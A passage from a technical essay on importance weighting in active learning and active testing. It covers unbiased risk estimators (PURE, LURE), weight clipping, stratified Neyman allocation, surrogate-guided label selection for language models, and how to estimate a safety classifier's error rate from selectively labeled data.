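The savings range from 18% to 60% of the labels, with little change in error. The Pima test set has only 230 items, so its three-point gain could easily be chance. The table compares these results with classifiers trained on all the labels, but doesn't include one trained on a random 40% of the Adult data, which might have done nearly as well.

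*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) analyzes the same scheme and again assumes a minimum probability above zero.

### Drawing from a pool without replacement

IWAL decides once, as each item arrives, whether to label it. Most projects have a fixed pool and draw items from it one at a time, removing each item once it is labeled. The Horvitz–Thompson weight depends on the probability that an item ends up in the sample. If the model changes after every label, calculating that probability requires summing over every order in which the labels could have arrived, which is impractical. But the team does know qₘ, the probability that the rule gave an item at the draw that picked it.

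The obvious weight, 1/(N·qₘ), where N is the size of the pool and qₘ is the probability of picking the item on draw m, gives estimates that are too low. Items already labeled can't be drawn again, so each weighted loss estimates the total loss of only the remaining items, divided by N. With ten labels drawn uniformly at random from a pool of 100 items, the weight falls from 1 for the first label to 0.91 for the tenth, and the estimate is 4.5% too low on average. A good selection rule makes this worse because it labels the items with high losses first. If the pool contains ten errors and the first five draws find five of them, the weighted loss from the sixth draw averages 5%, although the pool's error rate is 10%.

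Farquhar and colleagues fix this by adding back the losses that the team already knows. At draw m, their estimate of the risk is

aₘ = Lₘ / (N·qₘ) + (L₁ + … + Lₘ₋₁) / N

The first part estimates the loss on the remaining items, and the second counts the loss on the labeled ones exactly. Each aₘ is correct on average, and so is their average, called the plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE.

PURE gives early labels too much influence, because their losses also appear in every later aₘ. If ten labels are drawn uniformly at random from a pool of 100, each should have a weight of 1, but PURE gives the first a weight of 1.09 and the last 0.91.

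The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, removes this imbalance by giving later estimates slightly more influence than earlier ones. It can be written as a weighted average of the losses, (v₁L₁ + … + v_M·L_M) / M, with weights

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · ( 1/((N − m + 1)·qₘ) − 1 )

where M is the total number of labels. There are N − m + 1 items left at draw m, so a uniform draw would give each of them a probability of 1/(N − m + 1). The fraction inside the brackets compares that probability with the one the rule actually used. If they are equal, the weight is 1. If the rule favored the item, the weight is below 1, and if the rule disfavored it, the weight is above 1.

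For the first of ten draws from a pool of 100, (N − M)/(N − m) is 90/99, or 0.91. An item the rule picked with probability 0.05 gets a weight of 1 + 0.91 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.27. The table gives the weights for three probabilities at the first and last draws.

| Selection probability | Weight at the first draw | Weight at the tenth draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.002 | 4.64 | 5.49 |

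At the tenth draw only 91 items remain, so 0.01 is slightly below the uniform probability of 1/91 and the weight is slightly above 1. The average weight is 1 at every draw. If the team labels the whole pool, every weight is exactly 1 and LURE becomes the ordinary average.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that LURE is unbiased and consistent if every unlabeled item always has a selection probability of at least β/N, for some fixed β above zero. Under a mild extra condition, its variance is never higher than PURE's. They also found the ideal selection rule, which gives each item a probability proportional to its loss. The first part of aₘ is then the total remaining loss divided by N, whichever item the rule draws, so every estimate equals the pool's average loss exactly, even with one label. Nobody can use this rule, because it requires knowing the losses in advance. *Prediction-Powered Active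 Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) describes what people do in practice, which is to predict the losses with a second model and make each item's probability proportional to the square root of its expected squared loss. For errors that count as 0 or 1, this is the square-root rule that gave the best split of the 10,000 requests.

Farquhar and colleagues also checked the weights on fixed models. The unweighted average overestimated the risk because the rule picked the hardest items, and LURE removed this bias. For a neural network classifying handwritten digits, LURE's variance was similar to or lower than that of the unweighted average. For a linear regression with a poor selection rule, LURE's variance was high. Training on the weighted loss helped the regression but not the neural networks.

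### Turning a ranking into probabilities

Weights can't correct for selecting strictly by rank, because most items then have no chance of being selected. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways of turning a ranking into selection probabilities.

The first is a softmax, which makes each item's probability proportional to e raised to the power of a constant times its score. If three requests have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the constant is 5, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 1.6%. A larger constant brings the rule closer to always taking the top item, and a constant of zero makes the draw uniform.

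The other is a uniform share, the small probability ε of ignoring the ranking and drawing at random. With ε = 0.1 and a pool of 100, the top item has a 90.1% chance of being drawn and every other item has a 0.1% chance. At the first of ten draws, LURE gives the top item a weight of 0.10 and any other item a weight of 9.2. The estimate is unbiased, but the random draws get nearly all the weight, so the 90% of labels that go to top items add almost nothing to its precision.

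Combining a graded rule with uniform sampling works better. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues give each item (1 − ε) times its probability under the graded rule, plus ε divided by the number of remaining items. No item's probability can then fall below ε times its probability under uniform sampling, so no LURE weight can exceed 1/ε, or 10 when ε = 0.1. Hesterberg (1995) made the same point about importance sampling in general. Mixing some of the target distribution into the sampling distribution limits the weights (*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*).

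### What a team has to record

The weights depend on the probability the selection rule gave each item when it was drawn. A team that retrains its model after each batch has to store these probabilities with the batch, because the next model will give different ones. Errors in the stored probabilities cause errors in the estimate. If the easy requests in the pool of 10,000 had a 0.5% chance of selection but the team recorded 1%, the weighted estimate would be about 3.5% instead of 3.9%.

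Some datasets have no selection probabilities to record because nobody designed the selection. De Waal and Scholtus discuss such samples, which include opt-in online surveys. Statisticians then try to estimate the probabilities, predict the values for the rest of the population, or do both, and the quality of the result depends on how good their models are. For sets chosen by hard-example mining, importance weights are an alternative to Fithian and Hastie's log-odds correction if the selection probabilities were recorded.

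Very small labeling probabilities can make the weighted estimate unreliable, even when a team has recorded every probability and none is zero. Owen (2018) points out in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an infinite variance. Suppose uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rule uses each score as the probability of labeling, p. If the classifier errs on 5% of items at every score, the variance for each item is 0.05 × (1/p − 1) averaged over all scores, which is infinite because 1/p grows too fast near zero.

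### Effective sample size

A quick way to see how much the weights cost is the effective sample size,

(w₁ + … + w_M)² / (w₁² + … + w_M²)

which equals M if all the weights are equal and falls toward 1 if a single weight dominates. In the pool of 10,000, the sample has 90 weights of 100 and 500 weights of 2, which gives an effective sample size of about 111. If the team used these labels to estimate something unrelated to difficulty, such as the share of requests written in French, the 590 labels would be worth about 111 random ones.

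Elvira (2018) explains that the effective sample size is based on the ratio between the variances of plain and importance-weighted sampling. Comparing the actual variances for the error rate gives an effective sample size of about 400, instead of the 111 from the quick formula. The formula's value is lower because it ignores the losses, and here most of the errors are in the hard requests, where the weights are small. A low value is still a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a particular estimate is bad.

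### Clipping the weights

Clipping means replacing every weight above some limit with the limit itself. This reduces the variance of the estimate but introduces a bias, because the clipped items no longer count for all the items they represent. The table shows how clipping affects the estimated error rate in the pool of 10,000, where the true rate is 3.9%. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard deviation.

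| Largest weight allowed | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.90% | 0.96 points | 0.96 points |
| 50 | 3.45% | 0.50 points | 0.67 points |
| 20 | 3.18% | 0.26 points | 0.76 points |

Clipping the weights at 50 gives a smaller typical error than leaving them unclipped or labeling 590 randomly chosen requests. The advantage over no clipping disappears with more data. If the pool were ten times larger and the probabilities stayed the same, the unclipped estimate would have a typical error of 0.30 points, while the clipped one would still be 0.45 points too low on average and have a typical error of 0.48. The clipped estimate is too low because it undercounts errors on requests the classifier is confident about. This is a problem for a safety measurement because it makes the classifier look better than it is.

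*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes two alternatives to plain weights for training. If w is the ratio between an item's density in the population and in the labeled set, flattening replaces w with w to the power λ, for some λ between 0 and 1. Relative weighting replaces it with w / (1 − λ + λw), which can't exceed 1/λ. Both are more stable than plain weights, but they are biased. The bias can be large. With λ = 0.5, flattened weights would put the error rate in the pool of 10,000 at about 14%. A uniform share limits the weights without this bias because the team actually draws some of its items from the population.

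### Using a second model to reduce the noise

Predictions from another model can lower the variance without clipping. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues have a cheap model label the entire pool and calculate each item's loss against the cheap label. They then subtract from each true loss

λ · (loss against the cheap label − average of that loss over the pool)

and apply the LURE weights to the result. The term in brackets averages zero over the pool, so for any fixed λ the estimate is still unbiased even if the cheap labels are often wrong. With the best λ and the same selection probabilities, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. If the two vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 helps when ρ is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 helps when it is above 0.25. With a poorly chosen λ, the correction adds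 noise.

### Judging an estimate from a single run

A team normally collects its labels once, so it has to judge the noise in its estimate from those same labels. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used LURE to measure the loss of language models on text classification. The typical error of their estimates was 32% lower than with random sampling. They estimated the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses and measuring how much the average varied. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

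Such intervals can fail badly when the large weights belong to rare errors. In the pool of 10,000, the sample has a 40% chance of containing no errors on easy requests. The estimate is then about 3.0%, and the standard error calculated from the sample is only about 0.17 points, because none of the labeled errors has a large weight. The true rate of 3.9% is five standard errors away, and this gap can't be detected from the labels. With the better split, which labels 4% of the easy requests instead of 1%, the chance of finding no easy errors is about 2%.

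## Why importance weights often do little in neural networks

Weighted training moved the cut-off in the four-group example because every cut-off on that line makes mistakes, and the weights determine which mistakes count most. Many neural networks don't have this trade-off. They are overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than training examples, and can fit every label in the training set.

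### How the effect fades during training

Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this situation in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), multiplying the loss on one class by a constant. They tried 17 weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, with nine random starts each, and counted how many test images the network classified as dogs.

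The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it shrank with further epochs. By the end, most ratios gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. Byrd and Lipton also took a majority vote over the nine runs in each of the 17 settings and found that, on average, 82% of the settings agreed on a test image's label. Runs that differed only in their random start agreed 78% of the time. Voting removes some noise, which raises the 82% figure, but the weights appear to have changed individual predictions no more than a new random start did.

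Byrd and Lipton made the classes overlap by flipping 5% of the training labels. The network fitted the wrong labels too, and the importance weights still made almost no difference. In another test, they removed some of the images of one class and reduced the weight of the other class to compensate, but the trained network still favored the class with more images.

L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, preserved part of the effect of importance weighting, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A residual network also kept some of the effect after 1,000 epochs, but lost it when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. They couldn't explain why.

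Early stopping matters most for language models. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, which normally takes three or four epochs. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle, so the weights still have an effect in a normal run. But the size of that effect depends on when training stops or how strong the L2 penalty is, and neither is related to the selection probabilities the weights are meant to correct for.

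### Where the boundary ends up

Suppose a training set has only two requests on a line, a harmless one at −1 and a harmful one at 1. The model's score is a·x + b, and it classifies a request as harmful if the score is positive, so the boundary is at −b/a. The harmful request has a weight of 100. With an exponential loss, which behaves like the usual log loss once the labels fit well, training minimizes

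100 · e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−(a − b))

For any value of a, the best b is half the natural log of 100, or 2.3. The boundary is therefore at −0.77 when a is 3, at −0.23 when a is 10 and at −0.02 when a is 100. Once the model classifies both requests correctly, increasing a always lowers the loss, so a keeps growing. The weight only adds a fixed 2.3 to scores that grow without limit, so the boundary moves back toward 0, halfway between the two requests, where unweighted training would put it.

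The return is slow, because *a* grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general version for linear models on data that a straight boundary can separate. Whatever the weights, training converges to the max-margin boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. Their upper bound on the remaining distance shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the bound reached at 1,000 steps takes a million steps. Training converges faster if the heaviest weights are on the points nearest the boundary.

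Weights also have a lasting effect on examples the model can't separate. If the same text appears in a training set once as harmful and once as harmless, no classifier can fit both labels, and the weights determine the probability it gives that text. Near-duplicates are different, because a large network can memorize a separate label for each.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, including methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training. Their argument for a linear model with a squared loss goes as follows:

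1. Each training step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the parameters.
2. If there are more parameters than examples, the parameters can therefore move only in the directions that the inputs span.
3. Among the points that the parameters can reach in this way, exactly one fits every label (as long as no input is a combination of the others).
4. The weights change the route, but any training that brings the error to zero ends at that point.

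Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Unweighted training, weighted training and a method that favors the worst-performing group all ended with the same parameters. They also proved that for very wide neural networks, the difference from unweighted training vanishes as the width grows.

They also showed why a little regularization doesn't help. If the regularized network's training loss still falls below a small number ε, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted, unregularized network by at most a constant times √ε. A penalty therefore has to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse before the weights can matter. In the test with six images, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1 but different solutions with a penalty of 10.

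The proofs assume very long training and cover linear models and very wide networks, which may behave differently from the networks people use. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can make reweighting useful on some easy tasks, but they cite benchmarks on real applications where it brought no significant gain. Because the end point of training depends on the training examples and the starting parameters, they suggest collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model.

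### Keeping the weights effective

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that importance weights often do little because of the shape of the loss, not the size of the model. With an exponential loss e^(−z), where z is the score in favor of the correct label, a weight of 100 has the same effect as lowering z by about 4.6, because 100 · e^(−z) ≈ e^(−(z − 4.6)). That shift hardly matters once z is in the hundreds. If the loss were 1/z, a weight of 100 would have the same effect as dividing z by 100, which matters however large z becomes.

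Their loss therefore falls as a power of z. Above a chosen threshold β it is

loss = 1 / (z − (β − 1))^α

and below β it can be an ordinary loss, as long as the two pieces join smoothly. With α = 1, the boundary in the two-request example settles at about −0.65 instead of drifting back to 0.

The usual weights are still too weak under this loss. In the example, a weight ratio of 100 puts the boundary only 4.6 times (the cube root of 100) as far from the harmful request as from the harmless one. Wang and colleagues analyzed a linear classifier trained on τ times as many examples of one class as of the other and tested on equal numbers. Under their assumptions about how the classes are spread, weights of about τ³ on the rarer class make the test error fall toward zero as the data grow, while the max-margin classifier is wrong at least an eighth of the time. If harmless examples outnumber harmful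 ones by ten to one, the weight on the harmful ones should be about 1,000 instead of 10. In tests with neural networks on two image datasets, the new loss improved accuracy by as much as 9% over the weighted log loss.

Some changes to the scores can also work. Zhai and colleagues note that dividing the scores of different classes by different constants changes the solution that training reaches, while adding constants to them doesn't.

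A simpler option is to train fewer parameters. If a team freezes a network and retrains only its last layer, that layer may have fewer parameters than there are examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to set the importance weights in that case. A few hundred labels wouldn't be enough for a last layer with a thousand inputs, because it could still fit them all.

Byrd and Lipton suggest dropping examples instead of weighting them, since removing images did change their network's predictions. In the pool of 10,000 requests, the 590 labels included about 90 easy requests with a weight of 100 and 500 hard ones with a weight of 2. Keeping each label with a probability proportional to its weight would leave all 90 easy requests and about ten hard ones, which restores the population's mix of 90% easy and 10% hard. But it throws away about 490 labels that the team paid for, all on requests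 that the classifier finds difficult.

### Selection bias against overfitting

Weights can also make a network slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues trained models on actively chosen labels with and without the LURE weights. The weights helped linear regression, which came close to the best possible test loss with only a few labels. They also tested a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each. The network had about 80,000 parameters and classified handwritten digits from a version of MNIST with unbalanced classes and noisy labels. The weights raised its test loss by a small but significant amount and lowered its accuracy slightly more. In three variations, the weighted networks did slightly worse in two and about the same in one.

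Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two opposite errors in the training loss. Choosing hard examples raises the training loss above the risk, while overfitting lowers it, because a model fits its own training examples better than new ones. For example, if a network's risk is 0.50, overfitting might lower its training loss by 0.20 and the hard examples might raise it by 0.18, giving 0.48. Using importance weights to remove the effect of selection would leave 0.30, which is much further from the risk. On this account, choosing hard examples acts as a crude form of regularization.

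To test this explanation, they measured overfitting separately. After training, they computed the LURE estimate on the training labels and subtracted it from the risk measured on other data. LURE removes the selection bias, so the difference is due to overfitting. For linear regression, overfitting was small compared with the selection bias, so removing the bias helped. For the network on MNIST, the two were similar in size and opposite in sign. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, overfitting was much larger than the selection bias, so correcting the bias couldn't make much difference.

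They offer five rules of thumb:

1. Weights help more if the selection rule is close to the ideal one, with probabilities proportional to the losses.
2. They are more likely to help if the model is unlikely to overfit.
3. They have more effect on highly imbalanced datasets, where unweighted training gives too much influence to rare items that the rule selected.
4. They matter less if the training data don't represent the test data, because that mismatch will usually be larger than the selection bias.
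5. They cost little and usually help when a team is only testing a model, since there is no overfitting to offset.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested a prediction of the second rule in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. A depth uncertainty network is a Bayesian neural network that weights the predictions from its shallower and deeper layers. It favors the shallower layers when it has few labels, so it should overfit less, and the LURE weights should help it. Murray and colleagues trained these networks on nine regression datasets with 308 to 45,730 examples and repeated most experiments 40 times.

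The networks overfit less than a Bayesian network based on dropout, and the weights removed the selection bias from estimates of the risk, but training with the weights didn't improve the test loss. This is some evidence against the cancellation account, which predicts an improvement only if selection bias was larger than overfitting in these networks. The paper is inconsistent about which was larger. The study also used small regression problems and didn't repeat the MNIST experiment.

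Murray and colleagues propose a different explanation. A model's expected error is its squared bias plus its variance, and overfitting is part of the variance. Variance can only add to the error, so it can't cancel a bias. Importance weights reduce bias but increase variance, and in a flexible network the two changes may roughly offset each other. A few examples are enough to determine a linear model, so weights add little variance to it. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but Murray and colleagues didn't test it directly.

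### Reweighting in language-model fine-tuning

Reweighting is still popular for language models. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes it as one of the most prominent tools for improving training data. But the weights often emphasize certain examples rather than restore the mix of a population. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026), a question's weight is the share of the model's own attempts that fail, so a question the model answers correctly in three of four attempts has a weight of 0.25, and one it always answers correctly has a weight of zero.

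Researchers disagree about what to weight more heavily. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method that improved training by giving high-loss examples larger weights, while *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) recommends larger weights on low-loss examples to preserve what a model already knows. The choice also affects unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025), emphasizing the most important words removed the knowledge more completely, while emphasizing words the model had not yet unlearned preserved more of its other abilities.

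*PriFT* (2026) found that importance weights calculated from the model being trained drift as the model changes, mostly at the start of fine-tuning, and that the drift reinforces itself. Calculating the weights from the original pretrained model worked better, but fine-tuning that reference model on as few as 2,000 examples made it much less useful. Selection probabilities that a team stored when it chose the examples can't drift this way.

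It is unclear how well weights based on such probabilities work for fine-tuning large language models. Byrd and Lipton's BERT experiment suggests that they would have some effect over a few epochs, and that the effect would shrink if training continued until the model fitted every label.

### Reusing a weighted sample

A model often learns less from data that was actively chosen for a different model than from random examples. Unbiased weights might at least fix this problem. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggested that datasets chosen by IWAL, their importance-weighted method, would be reusable. Van Tulder and Loog (2022) examined this claim in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, calling a dataset reusable if a new model learns at least as much from it, on average, as from a random sample of the same size.

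Weights restore each region's share of the total but can't add detail about regions with few labels. Suppose a cluster holds 100 of the 10,000 requests in a pool, and the selection rule labels each of them with a probability of 1%. On average the cluster gets one label, and 37% of the time it gets none. A single label with a weight of 100 gives the cluster the right total weight, but the new model trains on only one example from the cluster. A random sample of 500 labels would contain about five requests from the cluster and miss it less than 1% of the time.

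van Tulder and Loog built a dataset where this matters. It has four clusters on a line with alternating labels, two large ones in the middle and a tiny one at each end with 1% of the examples. A linear classifier can't get the tiny clusters right, so IWAL with a linear classifier concentrates its labels near the middle. A more flexible classifier could learn all four clusters, but with small samples it did worse on IWAL's examples than on random ones.

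Large weights also make the new model less stable. In a second artificial dataset, a sparse ring of outliers surrounded two dense clusters. van Tulder and Loog used a linear classifier to select examples and then trained a quadratic one, which can draw curved boundaries. With 500 unlabeled examples to choose from, the quadratic classifier's error was 4.2% with IWAL and 2.8% with random selection. In many runs, a single heavily weighted outlier distorted the boundary. They had to tune the dataset carefully to produce this failure, and it didn't occur with the linear classifiers they tried.

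Across four existing datasets and six types of classifier, IWAL's examples were reusable in some combinations and worse than random ones in others. Removing the weights improved the results on one dataset and made them worse on another. On a mushroom dataset, IWAL did about as well as random selection, while uncertainty sampling did much worse.

van Tulder and Loog also worked out what it would take to guarantee reuse. The model that chooses the examples must be able to represent every classifier that the new model can, or the labels may contain too little information about the extra ones. The new model must also be able to represent the choosing model's best classifier. Both conditions are necessary, but even together they guarantee nothing for a limited number of labels. The one sufficient condition van Tulder and Loog found requires the two models to be almost the same. A team that uses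 a small filter to choose labels and later trains a much larger model on them would normally fail the first condition, even with perfect weights.

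## Measuring failure rates from selected examples

The error rate on selected examples depends on how they were selected, so it is not the classifier's overall failure rate. It can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order. In the pool of 10,000 requests, the team labeled about 90 of the 9,000 easy requests and 500 of the 1,000 hard ones. The existing classifier, A, misclassifies 1% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones. Suppose a possible replacement, B, misclassifies 4% of the easy requests and 20% of the hard ones.

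| Classifier | Error rate in the pool | Error rate on the labeled sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9% | 25.6% |
| B | 5.6% | 17.6% |

B looks much better on the labeled sample but would make 44% more mistakes in use. Weighting the labels restores the correct ranking on average.

Weights are more dependable here than in training because the model and its losses are fixed, so the weights only determine how much each loss counts in the average. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that there is no overfitting for the selection bias to offset. Weighting can't correct a test on the training labels, though. A network that has fitted all 590 labels has almost no loss on any of them, so no weighted average of those losses gives the true error rate.

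### Dividing labels between groups

Selection probabilities proportional to the losses would give the exact average, but a team can only predict how likely each request is to be an error. Probabilities proportional to that prediction work badly. In the pool, they would make a hard request 30 times as likely to be labeled as an easy one, so 590 labels would cover about 136 easy requests and 454 hard ones. Each error found on an easy request would have a weight of about 66, so the estimated error rate would have a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points, about the same as with random sampling. Making the probabilities proportional to the square root of the predicted chance of error, as in the best split of this pool, avoids the problem.

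Neyman allocation applies a similar idea to whole groups. The team splits the pool into groups, called strata, and labels a random sample from each. The number of labels for group h is

m_h ∝ N_h · σ_h

where N_h is the number of items in the group and σ_h is the standard deviation of their losses. For errors that count as 0 or 1, σ_h is √(e(1 − e)), where e is the group's error rate. The team then multiplies each group's measured error rate by its share of the pool and adds up the results.

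N_h · σ_h is 9,000 × 0.0995, or about 895, for the easy requests and 1,000 × 0.458, or 458, for the hard ones. Dividing 590 labels in that ratio gives about 390 easy and 200 hard. The table compares this split with others, ignoring the small gain from sampling without replacement.

| Method | Easy labels | Hard labels | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole pool | about 531 | about 59 | 0.80 points |
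| In proportion to group size | 531 | 59 | 0.71 points |
| Neyman allocation | 390 | 200 | 0.56 points |
| Equal numbers | 295 | 295 | 0.59 points |
| Mostly hard requests | 90 | 500 | 0.97 points |

Most of the labels go to the easy group because it is nine times as large as the hard group, while losses in the hard group vary only 4.6 times as much. A hard request is still 4.6 times as likely to be labeled as an easy one. But an error of one percentage point in the easy group's estimate shifts the overall estimate by 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 points for the same error in the hard group's estimate.

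The team has to guess σ_h before it has any labels. If it guessed that the classifier errs on only 0.1% of easy requests, it would label 226 easy and 364 hard ones, and its estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.64 points. This is worse than the best split but better than random sampling. Guessing that the classifier never errs on easy requests is dangerous, because the formula would then give the easy group no labels.

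### Language models that guide the choice

Choosing which test items to label, in order to measure a finished model with fewer labels, is known as active testing. Berrada and colleagues made it cheap enough for large language models by using a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the labels that people would give:

1. Label a small random set of items (50 for most tasks) and put them in the surrogate's prompt as examples. The surrogate needs no other training.
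2. Run the surrogate and the target, the model under test, once on every item in the pool.
3. Calculate the loss the target would have on each item if the surrogate's label probabilities were correct. Make the selection probability proportional to this expected loss.
4. Raise any probability that is less than a tenth of the uniform one to that level.
5. Draw items, have people label them, and average the target's losses with the LURE weights.

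If the surrogate gives a comment a 90% chance of being hateful and the target gives it 10%, the expected log loss is 2.08. If both give 90%, it is 0.33. The first comment is therefore about six times as likely to be labeled.

The surrogate can be much smaller than the target. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters worked well as a surrogate for testing the 70-billion version. Selecting items by the surrogate's uncertainty also worked well, and the target then has to process only the items that people label. In one test on movie reviews, labeling 200 selected reviews gave a slightly smaller error than labeling 400 random ones.

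Results on hate speech, the task closest to a safety filter, were mixed. The table shows the typical squared error of the estimate with 400 labels, as a percentage of the error with random sampling. Figures below 100% are improvements.

| Target model | Surrogate: Gemma-3 4B | Surrogate: Llama-2 7B | Surrogate: Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, no examples in prompt | 97% | 107% | 91% |
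| Llama-2 7B, 50 examples | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Llama-2 70B, no examples | 43% | 50% | 32% |
| Llama-2 70B, 50 examples | 96% | 104% | 103% |

The gain almost vanished for the 70B model with examples, the most accurate of the four. A good model makes fewer and less predictable errors, so a surrogate locates them less accurately.

A weak surrogate usually does little harm. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four answer choices per question, Gemma-3 1B answered about 25% of questions correctly, which is chance level, and the estimates it guided were about as good as those from random sampling. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, the 7B surrogate's scores did not correlate with the 70B model's actual losses, and using them to select examples again did no better than random sampling.

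Wrong labels did more damage. When the 70B model with examples was both target and surrogate on the movie reviews, the squared error was 3.4 times as large as with random sampling. The researchers checked the 45 reviews with the highest target losses and found that 75% were mislabeled. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. The error was probably large because two confident models agree about a clear review, which gives it a low selection probability and a large weight. If its label is wrong, a large loss is multiplied by that weight. The 7B surrogate did not have this problem in the same test.

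### Strata for written answers

Those tests covered short classification tasks, in which the model only chooses a label. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the LURE method to models that write out their reasoning before answering, and found that it did worse than random sampling on all four of its benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the weights given to individual items. If the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the target, the question gets a low selection probability and a large weight. Such mismatches were common, and a better measure of the surrogate's uncertainty didn't help.

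Their method replaces individual weights with strata:

1. A small model answers each question ten times.
2. The questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum. The rest are sorted by semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, and divided into four strata of equal size.
3. For each stratum, p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The number of labels is proportional to N_h · (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75).
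4. People label a random sample from each stratum, and the results are combined in proportion to stratum size.

The square root approximates the unknown σ_h. The estimate is unbiased even if this approximation is poor, as long as every stratum gets at least one label. The added 0.75 keeps strata in which the small model is almost always consistent from getting too few labels. It also limits how uneven the sampling can be. Because the square root is never more than 0.5, no question can be more than 1.67 times as likely to be labeled as another. In the pool of 10,000 requests, if p matched the classifier's accuracy in each group, the formula would give about 509 labels to easy requests and 81 to hard ones, for a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

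The table shows how many labels each method needed for the same precision.

| Benchmark | Random labels | Labels with strata | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic questions) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

On MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's over five budgets. Dividing the labels by stratum size alone gave 91.4%, and using the true σ_h, which nobody would know in practice, gave 82.8%. So a better formula for dividing the labels could add very little, and further gains would have to come from better strata. The method also saves few labels in absolute terms. With 30 random labels from GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the estimated accuracy of a model that answers 80% correctly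 has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and 22 labels chosen by the method give no more precision.

Liu and colleagues tested only questions whose answers a program can check. Deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful requires judging open-ended text, and grading errors could hide the gain from a better sample.

### Choosing human labels to correct a model's labels

Another way to save money is to have a language model label everything and use human labels to correct it. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters how a team chooses the texts that people label. They used 37 labeling tasks from published social science studies and 2,361 hypotheses, such as that one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. For each hypothesis, they checked whether model labels led to the same conclusion as human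 labels. With model labels alone, the risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest.

They compared three ways of choosing texts for people to label. One was random, one took the texts about which the model stated the lowest confidence, and one trained a second program to predict the model's errors and drew texts in proportion to the prediction, with 10% uniform sampling mixed in. The differences between the three were minor compared with the effect of how the human labels were used:

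- When human labels simply replaced the model's labels on the chosen texts, the analysis found a difference that wasn't there in 30–38% of cases, against the 5% that a significance test is supposed to allow.
- A statistical correction based on the active sampling probabilities brought this down to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. The corrections also missed many more real differences, in some cases by 60 percentage points.
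- Using only the human labels gave a false-positive rate of around 10% with 100 labels. With 1,000, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower than for any method that used the model's labels.

One of the corrections requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected, which rules out always taking the texts with the lowest confidence. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so their comparison provides little evidence about contested cases, where the choice of texts could matter more.

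### What an attack success rate measures

Red-teaming measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful behavior. This rate is an average over attacks, and ordinary users may rarely or never send requests like them. Attacks that people write have no selection probabilities, so weights can't turn the attack success rate into a failure rate for ordinary use.

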